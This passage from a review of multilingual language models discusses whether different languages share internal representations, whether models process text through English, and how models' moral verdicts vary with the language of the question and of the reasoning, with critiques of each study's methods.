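A shared space might arise because a single model has to process every language with the same parameters. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* by comparing models each trained on a single language. The models had the same design but shared no parameters, vocabulary or training text. A check found at most 0.1% English in the training text for each of the other languages.

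The researchers gave the models translations of the same sentences. The individual numbers in two models' hidden states are not comparable, so the researchers compared which sentences each model represents similarly. For example, an English model may represent a sentence about wolves much like one about dogs and unlike one about taxes, and they checked whether a German model does the same with the translations. Their measure, CKA, is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

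Across 36 pairs of languages, the average similarity in the last layer was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for sentences paired at random. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Translations also scored higher than random pairs in low-resource languages. In the middle layer, English and Swahili scored 0.82 for translations and 0.24 for random pairs. The same difference appeared among five larger models from different research groups, which averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for random pairs. Similarity increased with the amount of training text.

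A high score means that the two arrangements resemble each other, much as two maps of one city show the same relative distances even if only one has north at the top. Zhou and colleagues used about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences to calculate a rotation that would align the two arrangements, then tested it on new sentences. With the rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible transformations did worse, at about 81%.

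They also tested whether one model could use another's states. Suppose the English model processes "The capital of France is" while the German model processes a sentence to be completed with the capital of Japan. The researchers rotated the English model's state for "France" and put it in place of the German model's state for "Japan". In 85% of such cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the substituted country, here Paris. The figure was 98% when they used the German model's own state for that country, and about 50% when they used random numbers. With other target languages, the rotated English state had this effect in 66% to 85% of cases.

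These percentages include any increase in probability, even if the model's top answer stayed the same. The researchers also started the replacement at whichever layer gave the clearest result for each language. Still, they had fitted the rotation to whole sentences and never to questions about capitals, so its success is good evidence that the two models represent countries similarly.

Part of the similarity between languages must therefore come from what people write about. French and German texts both describe a world in which Paris is the capital of France and wolves resemble dogs, and models trained on either tend to represent those relations similarly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the sharing in multilingual models comes from this convergence, and the rest from learning the languages together.

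However, separate stores with similar contents could also produce high similarity scores. Even if an English model and a German model had perfectly matching maps, teaching the English one a new fact would leave the German one unchanged. This difference between similar and shared content also helps to explain why Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer of invented facts between languages. A model cannot work out an invented fact from the general structure of the world, so convergence does not help. To show that a single model has shared content, researchers need swaps like those in Claude, where features from English text work in French without any rotation.

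Languages that share a space in a multilingual model can alter each other's meanings. *Double Trouble* (2026) used 40 small-scale training runs to compare English-only models with models that also learned one of eight other languages. In 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed English concepts such as "wedding dress" differently from the English-only ones, even after the researchers had aligned the spaces. The differences were larger than those between separate runs of the English-only model. A concept could also move towards opposite ends of the same scale depending on which second language the model had learned.

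### Do models think in English?

Because English dominates the training text, many people have assumed that a model translates each question into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues published the first widely cited test of this idea, *Do Llamas Work in English?*, in 2024. They studied Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

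Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take the step that turns the final one into next-token probabilities and apply it to an earlier one. This method, called the logit lens, shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler and colleagues chose tasks with one obvious answer. For example, they showed the model four French words with Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", for which the correct answer is "花" ("flower"). They chose Chinese words that form a single token and have a single-token English translation, which let them read off the probability of each at every layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, they found three phases:

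| Layers | What the logit lens showed |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens, with no language ahead |
| 41–70 | A confident prediction, with the English word "flower" ahead |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word ahead |

The English word led for 30 layers, even though neither the question nor the answer was in English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model was working with concepts rather than translating through English, because most of the hidden state in the middle layers pointed in directions that have little effect on the choice of the next word. In their account, the model had learned mostly from English, so its concept of a flower lay closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, and the lens picked out the nearest word.

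Some later work supports a stronger role for English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, and that steering works better with directions taken from English text, even when the output is in another language. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model resembled its English states more closely for high-resource languages than for low-resource ones. The paper interprets this as convergence on an English-centred route. But it compared the other languages only with English, so the high-resource languages may all have resembled one another.

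*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tested whether models translate by first composing an English sentence, in which case their intermediate words should follow English word order. It used phrases such as "red apple", which is "pomme rouge" in French, with the noun first. When Llama 3 translated the phrase from German into French, the logit lens showed the English word "apple" in the middle layers. When the model translated into German, where the adjective comes first, the logit lens showed "red". The model had therefore settled on the target language's word order while its intermediate words were still English, which is hard to reconcile with translating a finished English sentence.

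The same paper replaced the hidden states in one translation with those from another, starting at different layers. In one example with Llama 3, states from layer 14 carried over only the word order. States from layer 17 also carried over the output language, and states from layer 19 carried over the content as well. The effect on word order alone was modest, and negligible in mGPT, a model trained on a balanced mixture of languages. The logit lens also showed no English words in mGPT's middle layers, which suggests that the English stage in other models reflects their training text.

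The middle layers can also show a mix of languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar lens to a model that answers questions about recordings. When the recordings and questions were in English, 52.6% of the leading words in the middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese. During a music clip, words for "music" appeared simultaneously in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. It is simpler to suppose that the model represents music and that several words lie close to that representation than to conclude from these readings that the model thinks about English recordings partly in Chinese.

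Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its middle layers use multilingual features, but the features that promote words for "large" have stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features that select the language. On this account, English is the default output language.

### Different probes, different latent languages

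A model's "latent language" is the language that its intermediate layers appear to favour. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested whether different ways of measuring it agree. They applied three main kinds of probe to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and up to 27 languages.

| Probe | How it works | How it may affect the result |
|---|---|---|
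| Logit lens | Converts an intermediate state directly into words | It finds the nearest output words, which are often English |
| Tuned lens | Learns to predict the final state from the intermediate one, then converts that into words | It aims at the final output, so it may remove signs of an English stage |
| Geometric probe | Learns which region the states of each language occupy, then finds the region a new state most resembles | It learns from states labelled by input language, so it may favour traces of that language |

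The geometric probe uses a Gaussian mixture model. For each layer, it describes each language's states as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread, then calculates the probability that a new state belongs to each cloud.

Bayazit and colleagues first used translation tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues, with no English in the question or the answer. Under the logit lens, Llama-2 often gave English words a high probability. Aya-23, which was designed to be multilingual, did this less, and Apertus, which is even more multilingual, did it least.

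They then used exam questions in ten languages other than English. There was no single expected word, so they generated short continuations from the intermediate states and used software to identify the language. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than the tuned lens and the geometric probe did, and both of those favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Between the middle of the model and three quarters of the way through, the logit lens still strongly favoured English, while the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question.

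These results are compatible because a hidden state can lie among the states that Turkish text usually produces and still be closer to an English output word than to a Turkish one. The geometric probe measures the first property and the logit lens measures the second. Neither property clearly shows which language the model is working in.

However, the states measured by the geometric probe did not always most resemble the language of the question. In Llama-2, some most resembled English and others a third language. In Aya-23, the resemblance to English rose for a few layers and then fell. In Apertus, states often most resembled a third language, but almost never English. In OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, states stayed close to a single language throughout. A claim about "the latent language of language models" therefore has to specify the model and the probe.

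The researchers also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus, whose developers had released intermediate versions, through pretraining. The two kinds of probe seldom agreed on a language at any stage. Further training on instructions made little difference, although the researchers had expected it to push the models towards English.

Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which probe is right, because there is no independent record of a model's "true" latent language. They did not alter the hidden states to see which probe's reading predicted the model's behaviour, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the disagreement between probes undermines any conclusion that rests on just one. The claim that models think in English, for example, depends heavily on the logit lens.

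A better lens may not settle the question. The logit lens assumes that all layers encode information in the same way, which makes it unreliable in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects the words the model produces later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Its readings become meaningful in earlier layers than those of the logit lens, but they are still mostly noise in the first third of the model. It also covers only content that the model is ready to put into words, which excludes most of the model's features.

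The part of a model's internal state that can be put into words may not match the language the model is writing in. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment from the same research in which Claude, after an intervention, kept writing fluent Spanish but called it French. The model apparently used one representation to write in a language and another to name it.

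### Language identity in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) found that the language of a text is not hard to detect in the middle layers, although one might expect it to be if those layers contain shared meanings. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence.

One experiment used 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French translations and calculated the average position of each language's sentences in the model. In layer 8, in the middle of the model, 98% or 99% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's average. The share was about the same in the first and last layers, although the language clusters overlapped slightly more in the middle.

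In another experiment, a simple classifier learned to identify about 200 languages from the hidden states. Its average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every other layer. Random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

Spelling alone could explain part of this. Thai, for example, has its own script, and the classifier identified it almost perfectly. But Martins and Dunn also collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They placed each one after a sentence clearly in one language, then measured only the model's states for the ambiguous sentence. The position of those states shifted with the language of the preceding sentence, although the ambiguous sentence was the same. The states therefore reflected the language of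 the context as well as the spelling.

Martins and Dunn argue that all layers contain information about language and differ only in how strongly they express it. They say this challenges the description of the middle layers as "language-agnostic", but they do not rule out shared concepts in those layers. Shared concepts are compatible with their finding because one hidden state can carry both the meaning and the language of a text.

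A simplified example with only two numbers per state shows how. Let the first number represent meaning and the second represent language.

| Word | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|
| small (English) | 1 | 10 |
| hot (English) | 4 | 10 |
| petit (French, "small") | 1 | −10 |
| chaud (French, "hot") | 4 | −10 |

"Small" is 3 units from "hot" and 20 units from "petit", so a plot of these states would show an English cluster and a French cluster. A classifier could identify the language every time. Yet the meaning is stored identically in both languages. A probe trained to read the first number from English words would work perfectly on French ones, and subtracting each language's average position would give "small" and "petit" the same position.

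Clusters therefore show that the differences between languages are large compared with the differences between sentences, but not whether the languages share meanings. Real states have many more numbers (2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B), and meaning and language may not separate as neatly in them. But Lindsey and colleagues could change either the language or the meaning of Claude's answer without changing the other, so the two must be at least partly separate in Claude.

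Information about language has to survive in every layer of a model that replies in the right language. Each layer receives only the states that the previous layer produced, not the original text. If layer 8 erased all information about the language, the later layers would have no information about whether to produce Spanish or Portuguese. Martins and Dunn's result therefore rules out only an extreme version of the shared-space hypothesis, in which the middle layers contain nothing but concepts.

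Llama 3.2 1B shows both patterns. Harrasse and colleagues found that its features become more multilingual in the middle layers, yet Martins and Dunn could still identify the language in those layers. The successful swaps in Claude fit poorly with the hypothesis that each language has an entirely separate store of meaning, but those swaps involved words like "small" and "hot". A model might represent a value, such as disapproval of cruelty, with a direction that combines meaning and language, so researchers have to test values directly.

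## Do models give different moral answers in different languages?

The most direct test is to ask a model the same moral question in several languages and compare the answers. Most researchers who have done this report differences, but misunderstanding of the question may explain some of them, as it may with people.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) tested 19 models, ranging from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1, in 107 languages. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The questions came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers from people around the world about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. For example, the car might have to hit either a boy or an elderly man.

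The researchers wrote 460 scenarios in English and translated them with Google Translate. They presented each scenario with the options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. Models often avoid such questions, so the researchers ended every prompt with a partial answer stating that the car "should save" one of the two.

They summarised each model's answers in a language as six preferences: how often it saved humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over those of low status. They then measured the distance between these six shares and the shares among people:

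M = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²)

Here m₁ is the model's share for the first preference and h₁ is the human share. M is 0 if the model and human shares match perfectly and about 2.45 (the square root of 6) if they are at opposite extremes. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to people, with an average of 0.55 across languages, giving more weight to those with more speakers. GPT-4o Mini was furthest away, at 1.45, largely because its preferences tended to be all-or-nothing. For example, it saved humans over pets every time.

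This score compares one model with a whole population, which can give odd results. The human shares below are invented for illustration.

| Preference | People | Model that answers at random | Model that always sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| More lives over fewer | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Young over old | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| High status over low | 65% | 50% | 100% |
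| Fit over unfit | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Women over men | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Distance from people (M) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

By this score, a model that answers at random appears closer to people than one that agrees with the majority on every question. If a model understands a language poorly, its answers should move towards 50%, so its score may improve.

That possibility weakens one of the main conclusions. Jin and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a model's answers in a language differ from people's and how many people speak that language (−0.07 to 0.09, none significant). They take this as evidence that models are not less aligned in low-resource languages. But the number of speakers is also a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hausa, for example, has far more speakers than Danish but much less text on the web.

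The answers varied between languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the distance was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The researchers sorted the languages into four groups according to this model's preferences. In three groups, it always saved humans over pets, and in the fourth it did so less often. Nearly all of the 24 languages in the fourth group have little training text, including Hausa, Maori, Somali and Yoruba. Dutch is the clearest exception. The model may often have misread the question in these languages, which is a simpler explanation than a stronger preference for saving animals. Poor comprehension can't explain the whole grouping, though, since some low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Khmer, were in other groups.

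### Telling the model which values to apply

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) found a way to check whether a model understood a dilemma. They tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, all since superseded, in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The four dilemmas included whether a man should steal a drug. The model could answer that the person should act, that the person should not act, or that it couldn't decide.

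Without further guidance, ChatGPT gave conflicting answers in English and Hindi on all four dilemmas. GPT-4 was more consistent, but on one dilemma its usual answer in most other languages was the opposite of its English answer.

The researchers then added a policy to each prompt, such as putting loyalty to a friend ahead of professional impartiality, and told the model to decide strictly by it. Every policy had a counterpart that reversed the priority, so a model that ignored the policies and always gave its own preferred answer would be right about half the time.

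| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 88.4% | 49.8% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 87.2% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Arabic | 79.4% | 59.5% | 47.3% |
| Swahili | 71.5% | 49.8% | 41.2% |
| Chinese | 69.9% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Hindi | 62.7% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

GPT-4 could usually apply a stated value in English but often failed to in Hindi. So when the prompt states no value, a different answer in Hindi does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 holds different values in that language.

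Agarwal and colleagues distinguish bias, when a model keeps its own answer although the policy requires the other one, from confusion, when it abandons its own answer although the policy supports it. A model with strong views would show bias, while one that had lost track of the dilemma would also show confusion. Both errors varied with the language and the dilemma. The researchers leave open whether the differences between languages reflect culture or just poor performance.

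The effective sample was also smaller than the 30 runs per dilemma in each language. The researchers ran each of six orders of the options five times, but they set the models to choose the most probable word every time, so the repeats added little. Many of the agreement rates are multiples of one sixth, as they would be if only the order of the options affected the answers.

### Comparing models with native speakers

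In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. They have since revised the paper to cover 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including newer ones such as versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

They used two sets of moral questions written in English and one written in Chinese, and machine-translated each into the other languages. A fourth set, UniMoral, needed no translation because native speakers of each language had judged its dilemmas in that language. It supplied 194 items per language, each with a choice between two actions. The score is weighted F1, which measures agreement with the human answers, with 1 being perfect agreement.

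| Language | Agreement with native speakers (UniMoral) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that models make systematically different moral judgments in different languages, and that translation cannot explain the differences. Their other figures suggest a different interpretation for some languages. On UniMoral, the models' choices in English, Spanish and Russian differed in only 9% to 13% of cases. If the human answers had been the same in all three languages, accuracy could not have differed by more than 13 percentage points. But the models' F1 score was 0.18 lower in Russian than in English. F1 is not quite the same as accuracy, but the gap suggests that the human answers differed too. The models may have scored worse in Russian partly because they gave the same answer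 as in English when Russian speakers answered differently from English speakers.

The Hindi score of 0.32 is lower than random guessing would produce. A model that always chose the same action would score 0.33 if each action were right half the time. Replies without a usable answer could also lower the score, and the one example that the paper presents in detail includes such a reply in Hindi. The low score is therefore more likely to reflect a failure to do the task than a distinctive morality.

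In the example, someone has stopped exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The model accepted this reason in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, it called the decision unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless, which is an argument for stopping. The model seems to have confused what it was judging, but a researcher who looked only at the verdicts would record a moral difference.

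On the questions originally written in Chinese, the models did best in Russian, with a score of 0.51. These questions also had two possible answers, so even the best score was close to chance and the order of the languages means little.

Farid and colleagues also tested whether models adopt the values of the people who speak each language. The native speakers who judged UniMoral had completed a questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The researchers checked whether people's scores for each concern predicted the models' choices in the same language. Only four of the 30 combinations of language and concern showed a significant link, and chance alone would produce one or two. Care did not predict the models' choices in any language. Fairness had opposite effects in English and Spanish, and there were no significant links in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

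This is evidence against the idea that a model switches to a community's values when it switches to that community's language. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had shown how well the same questionnaire predicts people's own choices, because 194 dilemmas may be too few to detect weak links.

The models' explanations differed less than their scores. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B according to ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages, between 38% and 56%, while deontology came first in Hindi at 38%. However, some prompts named the theory to use, such as one that told the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. These instructions may explain part of the similarity between languages.

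They also searched the public training data of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases from its replies. Only about 3% of the words in its English replies overlapped with the retrieved text, so the model was not simply copying moral arguments. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the reply (89% for Chinese). But a Chinese phrase is very unlikely to match an English page exactly, so this search could not detect values the model had learned in English and expressed in Chinese.

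### Tests of models from 2026

In March 2026, an informal test compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and their smaller versions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. The prompts were in only a few languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and each average score came from 20 replies.

Arabic prompts shifted scores in broadly the same way in all the models. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower than in other languages, while religion, Islam and Christianity scored higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. Both larger models gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which people might not expect from local opinion.

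The larger models' scores varied more between languages. The average standard deviation was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each smaller model. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), so it may be due to chance rather than model size.

Four models from two companies shifted the same way in Arabic, so random variation is unlikely to explain the shift. The translation or the question itself could still have caused it. A model could consider abortion important without considering it positive, and the single score does not show which judgment changed. A model might also take "society" to mean an Arabic-speaking one when the prompt is in Arabic, so a low score could be a description of local attitudes.

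Models look much more stable on yes-or-no questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, GPT-5.4 almost always voted the same way on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and Claude did so on 93.8% of them. These languages are culturally closer to each other than English is to Arabic. The answer format also matters, because a model whose support for a proposal fell from 85 to 70 on a 100-point scale would still vote yes, while a fall from 52 to 48 would reverse its vote.

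*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) measured how accurately models judge values in different languages. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages when the prompt gave only definitions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more detailed scoring guide reduced this gap from 16 points to 11, so at least part of the gap came from how well the model understood the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap below 12 points with both prompts, but did poorly in Urdu, where its predecessor Opus 4.5 had done well. Results for one model therefore may not hold for the next version, and all of these models already have successors.

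Some comparisons find that a model has the same moral priorities in two languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 put responsibility to society and professional duty ahead of kindness and personal autonomy in both English and Chinese. This finding comes from an overall reading of the model's written reasoning, not a count of its answers.

### How a test can create or hide a difference

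Translation is the most obvious problem. *MET* (2026) criticises multilingual moral tests that translate questions directly without adapting items specific to one culture. Even a literal translation is hard to check in many languages. Jin and colleagues asked online workers to rate the study's translations from 1 to 5, but received ratings for only 44 of the 107 languages. Southern Sotho scored 5.00 and Polish 2.26, each from a single rater. English scored 4.53 even though it needed no translation, so the ratings were unreliable.

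Farid and colleagues used software to convert scenarios and their translations into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and found that translations of the same scenario had similar lists. This method can confirm that two texts describe the same situation, but it could easily miss a change from "must" to "should", which may be enough to change a moral judgment. Agarwal and colleagues used only four dilemmas, so they could translate the texts back into English, inspect them by hand and have native speakers help validate them.

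Rewording a question can change a model's answer about as often as translating it does. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each scenario in 14 languages. Two paraphrases in the same language produced different answers 19% of the time. On benchmarks originally written in English, Farid and colleagues found that models' answers in English differed from those in Spanish, Russian and Chinese 18% to 21% of the time. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough.

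Random variation between replies is easier to control. Suppose a model's scores for one topic have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 20 replies then has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.2. A gap of less than 6 points could easily be chance. More replies would reduce this error, but however many replies are collected for one translated prompt, they can't show how the model would have scored on another translation.

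A non-significant result means that the test failed to find a difference. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that most comparisons between languages were not significant, but mistakenly treats this as a sign of inconsistency. The paper's accuracy figures are more informative. On one set of moral questions, five models scored between 86% and 96% in English and between 54% and 87% in Vietnamese.

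Models refuse more often in some languages than in others, which makes their answers harder to compare. In the Swiss test, the Mistral model voted yes in 17% of its German answers and 82% of its Romansh answers. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. If the refusals counted as no votes, the Romansh figure would fall to about 48%. That is still higher than the German figure, but the gap would be less than half as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times when asked in Hindi to score topics, which left no Hindi scores to compare.

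Forcing an answer creates the opposite problem, because a model must then choose even if it has no settled preference. Jin and colleagues found that models readily answered questions about species and the number of lives but avoided questions about gender. When they altered four open models to refuse less often, the models' preferences moved closer to people's, so the original gap partly reflected safety training.

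Numerical scales can hide differences as well. In the other languages, Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly every topic between 60 and 70 points. Its scores may vary little between languages because its values are stable, or only because it avoids taking a position.

| Study | Check on translation | Check on wording or chance | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Ratings for 44 languages and translation back into English | Both orders of the options, and five paraphrases for two models | Began the answer for the model, and altered four models to refuse less |
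| Agarwal and colleagues | Translation back into English, and help from native speakers | Six orders of the options, five runs each | Offered "can't decide" as an answer |
| Farid and colleagues | Comparison of meaning by software, and one set of questions judged by native speakers | Several datasets and 13 models | Required a decision in a fixed format |
| March 2026 test | Acknowledged that translation was imperfect | 20 replies for each average | Recorded refusals separately |

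In most of these tests, the reasoning language may have changed along with the input language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varies the two separately.

### Is there a foreign-language effect in models?

None of these tests shows models becoming more willing to push the man off the footbridge in languages with little training text, but none was well designed to find such a shift.

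Jin and colleagues measured how often models saved the larger group, but in their dilemmas a car must hit one of two groups, which is more like diverting a trolley than pushing a man in front of it. Using a foreign language has little effect on how people make that kind of choice, so a model that behaved exactly like a person might show no shift between languages. Agarwal and colleagues used four dilemmas about conflicts such as friendship against professional duty, none of which involves killing one person to save several.

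*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave the footbridge dilemma to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet but did not compare each model's answers between languages. Both models refused to push the man, but chose to flip a switch when that was an option. The study compared them with Iranians who answered in Persian, their first language, or in English, their second. Of these participants, 37% would push the man when asked in Persian and 35% when asked in English, so the usual effect of answering in a second language did not appear.

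Researchers may need a more sensitive measure than yes-or-no answers to find an effect in models that firmly refuse. If the probability of "yes" rose from 1% in English to 10% in Swahili, the most likely answer would still be "no" in both languages. Researchers could read these probabilities directly from an open model.

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues that people struggle to express moral reasons in a foreign language. Explaining why a person must not be used as a means takes much more language than saying that one death is better than five. On this account, explanations in a weaker language should be shorter and focus more on outcomes. Qwen3.5-27B's explanations in Hindi were indeed shorter and contained fewer words with moral associations. But they appealed to duty more than its explanations in the other five languages did, which is the opposite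 of what the account predicts.

Dias Costa also describes a proposal that a foreign language weakens both moral concerns by the same proportion. Suppose that in the footbridge dilemma, reluctance to harm has a strength of 10 and concern for the five people has a strength of 6. If both fall by a fifth, to 8 and 4.8, the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2 and more people will agree to push. In the switch dilemma, where concern for the five is already stronger, the same proportional loss would make people slightly less willing to divert the trolley. A model that only partly understood a low-resource language could behave in the same way without holding different values in that language.

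The similarity between languages matters for people too. Dias Costa cites an experiment in which speakers of Swedish and Norwegian showed no foreign-language effect, while speakers of Swedish and French did. On the benchmarks written in English, the models' English answers likewise differed least from their Spanish answers, with 18% disagreement compared with 21% for Chinese. This is only weak support for a parallel with people, because the difference is small and the models also learned from different amounts of Spanish and Chinese text.

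## Does a moral verdict follow the language of the question or of the reasoning?

Li and colleagues gave a language model a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and he has been dating her for only six months. The model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given the dilemma in English but supported the parents when given a Chinese translation.

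The model may have understood the Chinese text differently, or understood it the same way but judged it differently because it was reasoning in Chinese. An ordinary test can't distinguish these explanations, because the input language and the reasoning language change together. Li and colleagues therefore added two mismatched conditions, in which the model reasoned in Chinese about the English text and in English about the Chinese text. In this case, the model condemned the parents whenever it reasoned in English and supported them whenever it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the text was in.

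### The crossed design

Li and colleagues measured how common this is using 1,895 dilemmas. Of these, 847 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole", meaning in the wrong. The other 1,048 came from a Chinese collection of moral questions, which they rewrote in the style of the Reddit posts. Language models translated the first set into Chinese and the second into English.

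Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4 and Ernie-4.5 from the Chinese company Baidu, judged the dilemmas in all four conditions. Their developers have since released newer models. Li and colleagues could test four others only in the matched conditions. Two of these, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to.

The researchers set the reasoning language with an instruction such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Such an instruction controls the language of the steps a model writes, but not necessarily the computation behind them.

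The blame rate is the share of dilemmas in which the model decides that the author acted wrongly. If Y(input, reasoning) is the blame rate in one condition, and EN and CN stand for English and Chinese, the two effects are:

Input effect = ½ × (|Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)|)

Reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)|)

Each formula averages two differences in blame rate, each found by changing one language while keeping the other fixed. The blame rates below are invented for illustration.

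| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 45% | 37% |
| Chinese dilemma | 42% | 36% |

Translating the dilemma from English to Chinese lowers the blame rate by 3 points when the model reasons in English and by 1 point when it reasons in Chinese, so the average input effect is 2 points. Changing the reasoning language from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points for English dilemmas and 6 for Chinese ones, so the average reasoning effect is 7 points. An ordinary test would compare only the 45% blame rate when both are in English with the 36% rate when both are in Chinese, and would not show how much of the 9-point gap came from each change.

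### Average shifts and changed verdicts

The table gives averages for the nine models. The lower rows show the flip rate, the share of dilemmas whose verdict changes between two conditions.

| Measure | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Input effect on the blame rate | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Reasoning effect on the blame rate | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Flip rate, input language changed | 18% | 16% |
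| Flip rate, reasoning language changed | 18% | 13% |
| Flip rate, both changed | 21% | 18% |

Changing the reasoning language shifts the blame rate about twice as much as changing the input language does. But changing the input language flips the verdict as often as changing the reasoning language on the Reddit dilemmas, and more often on the Chinese ones.

The two measures disagree because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the blame rate. With the invented rates above, translating 100 dilemmas might change 10 verdicts from blame to no blame and 7 the other way, which makes 17 flips but lowers the blame rate by only 3 points. Changing the reasoning language might change 12 verdicts from blame to no blame and 4 the other way, which makes only 16 flips but lowers the blame rate by 8 points.

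Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of verdicts in which the model and the dilemma were the same but the reasoning language differed. The verdict changed in 2,518 pairs, or 19.3%. In 1,710 of these, the model blamed the dilemma's author only when reasoning in English, and in the other 808 only when reasoning in Chinese. The net difference of 902 is 6.9% of all pairs, close to the average shift in the table. Translating the dilemma changed verdicts about as often but moved the blame rate half as much, so those changes must have been more evenly balanced between the two directions.

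This balance suggests that many of the input-language flips have little to do with language, since rewording alone can change a close verdict in either direction, as it did in the multilingual trolley problems. Li and colleagues did not measure how often a verdict changes when someone rewords a dilemma in English, so they can't say how many of the 16% to 18% would have flipped anyway. The reasoning-language flips are harder to explain by rewording, because about two thirds of them went in the same direction.

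The last row of the table also suggests that the flips are concentrated in close cases. If translation and reasoning language affected different dilemmas, changing both would flip the verdict in about 36% of the Reddit dilemmas, the sum of the two separate effects. Changing both flipped 21%.

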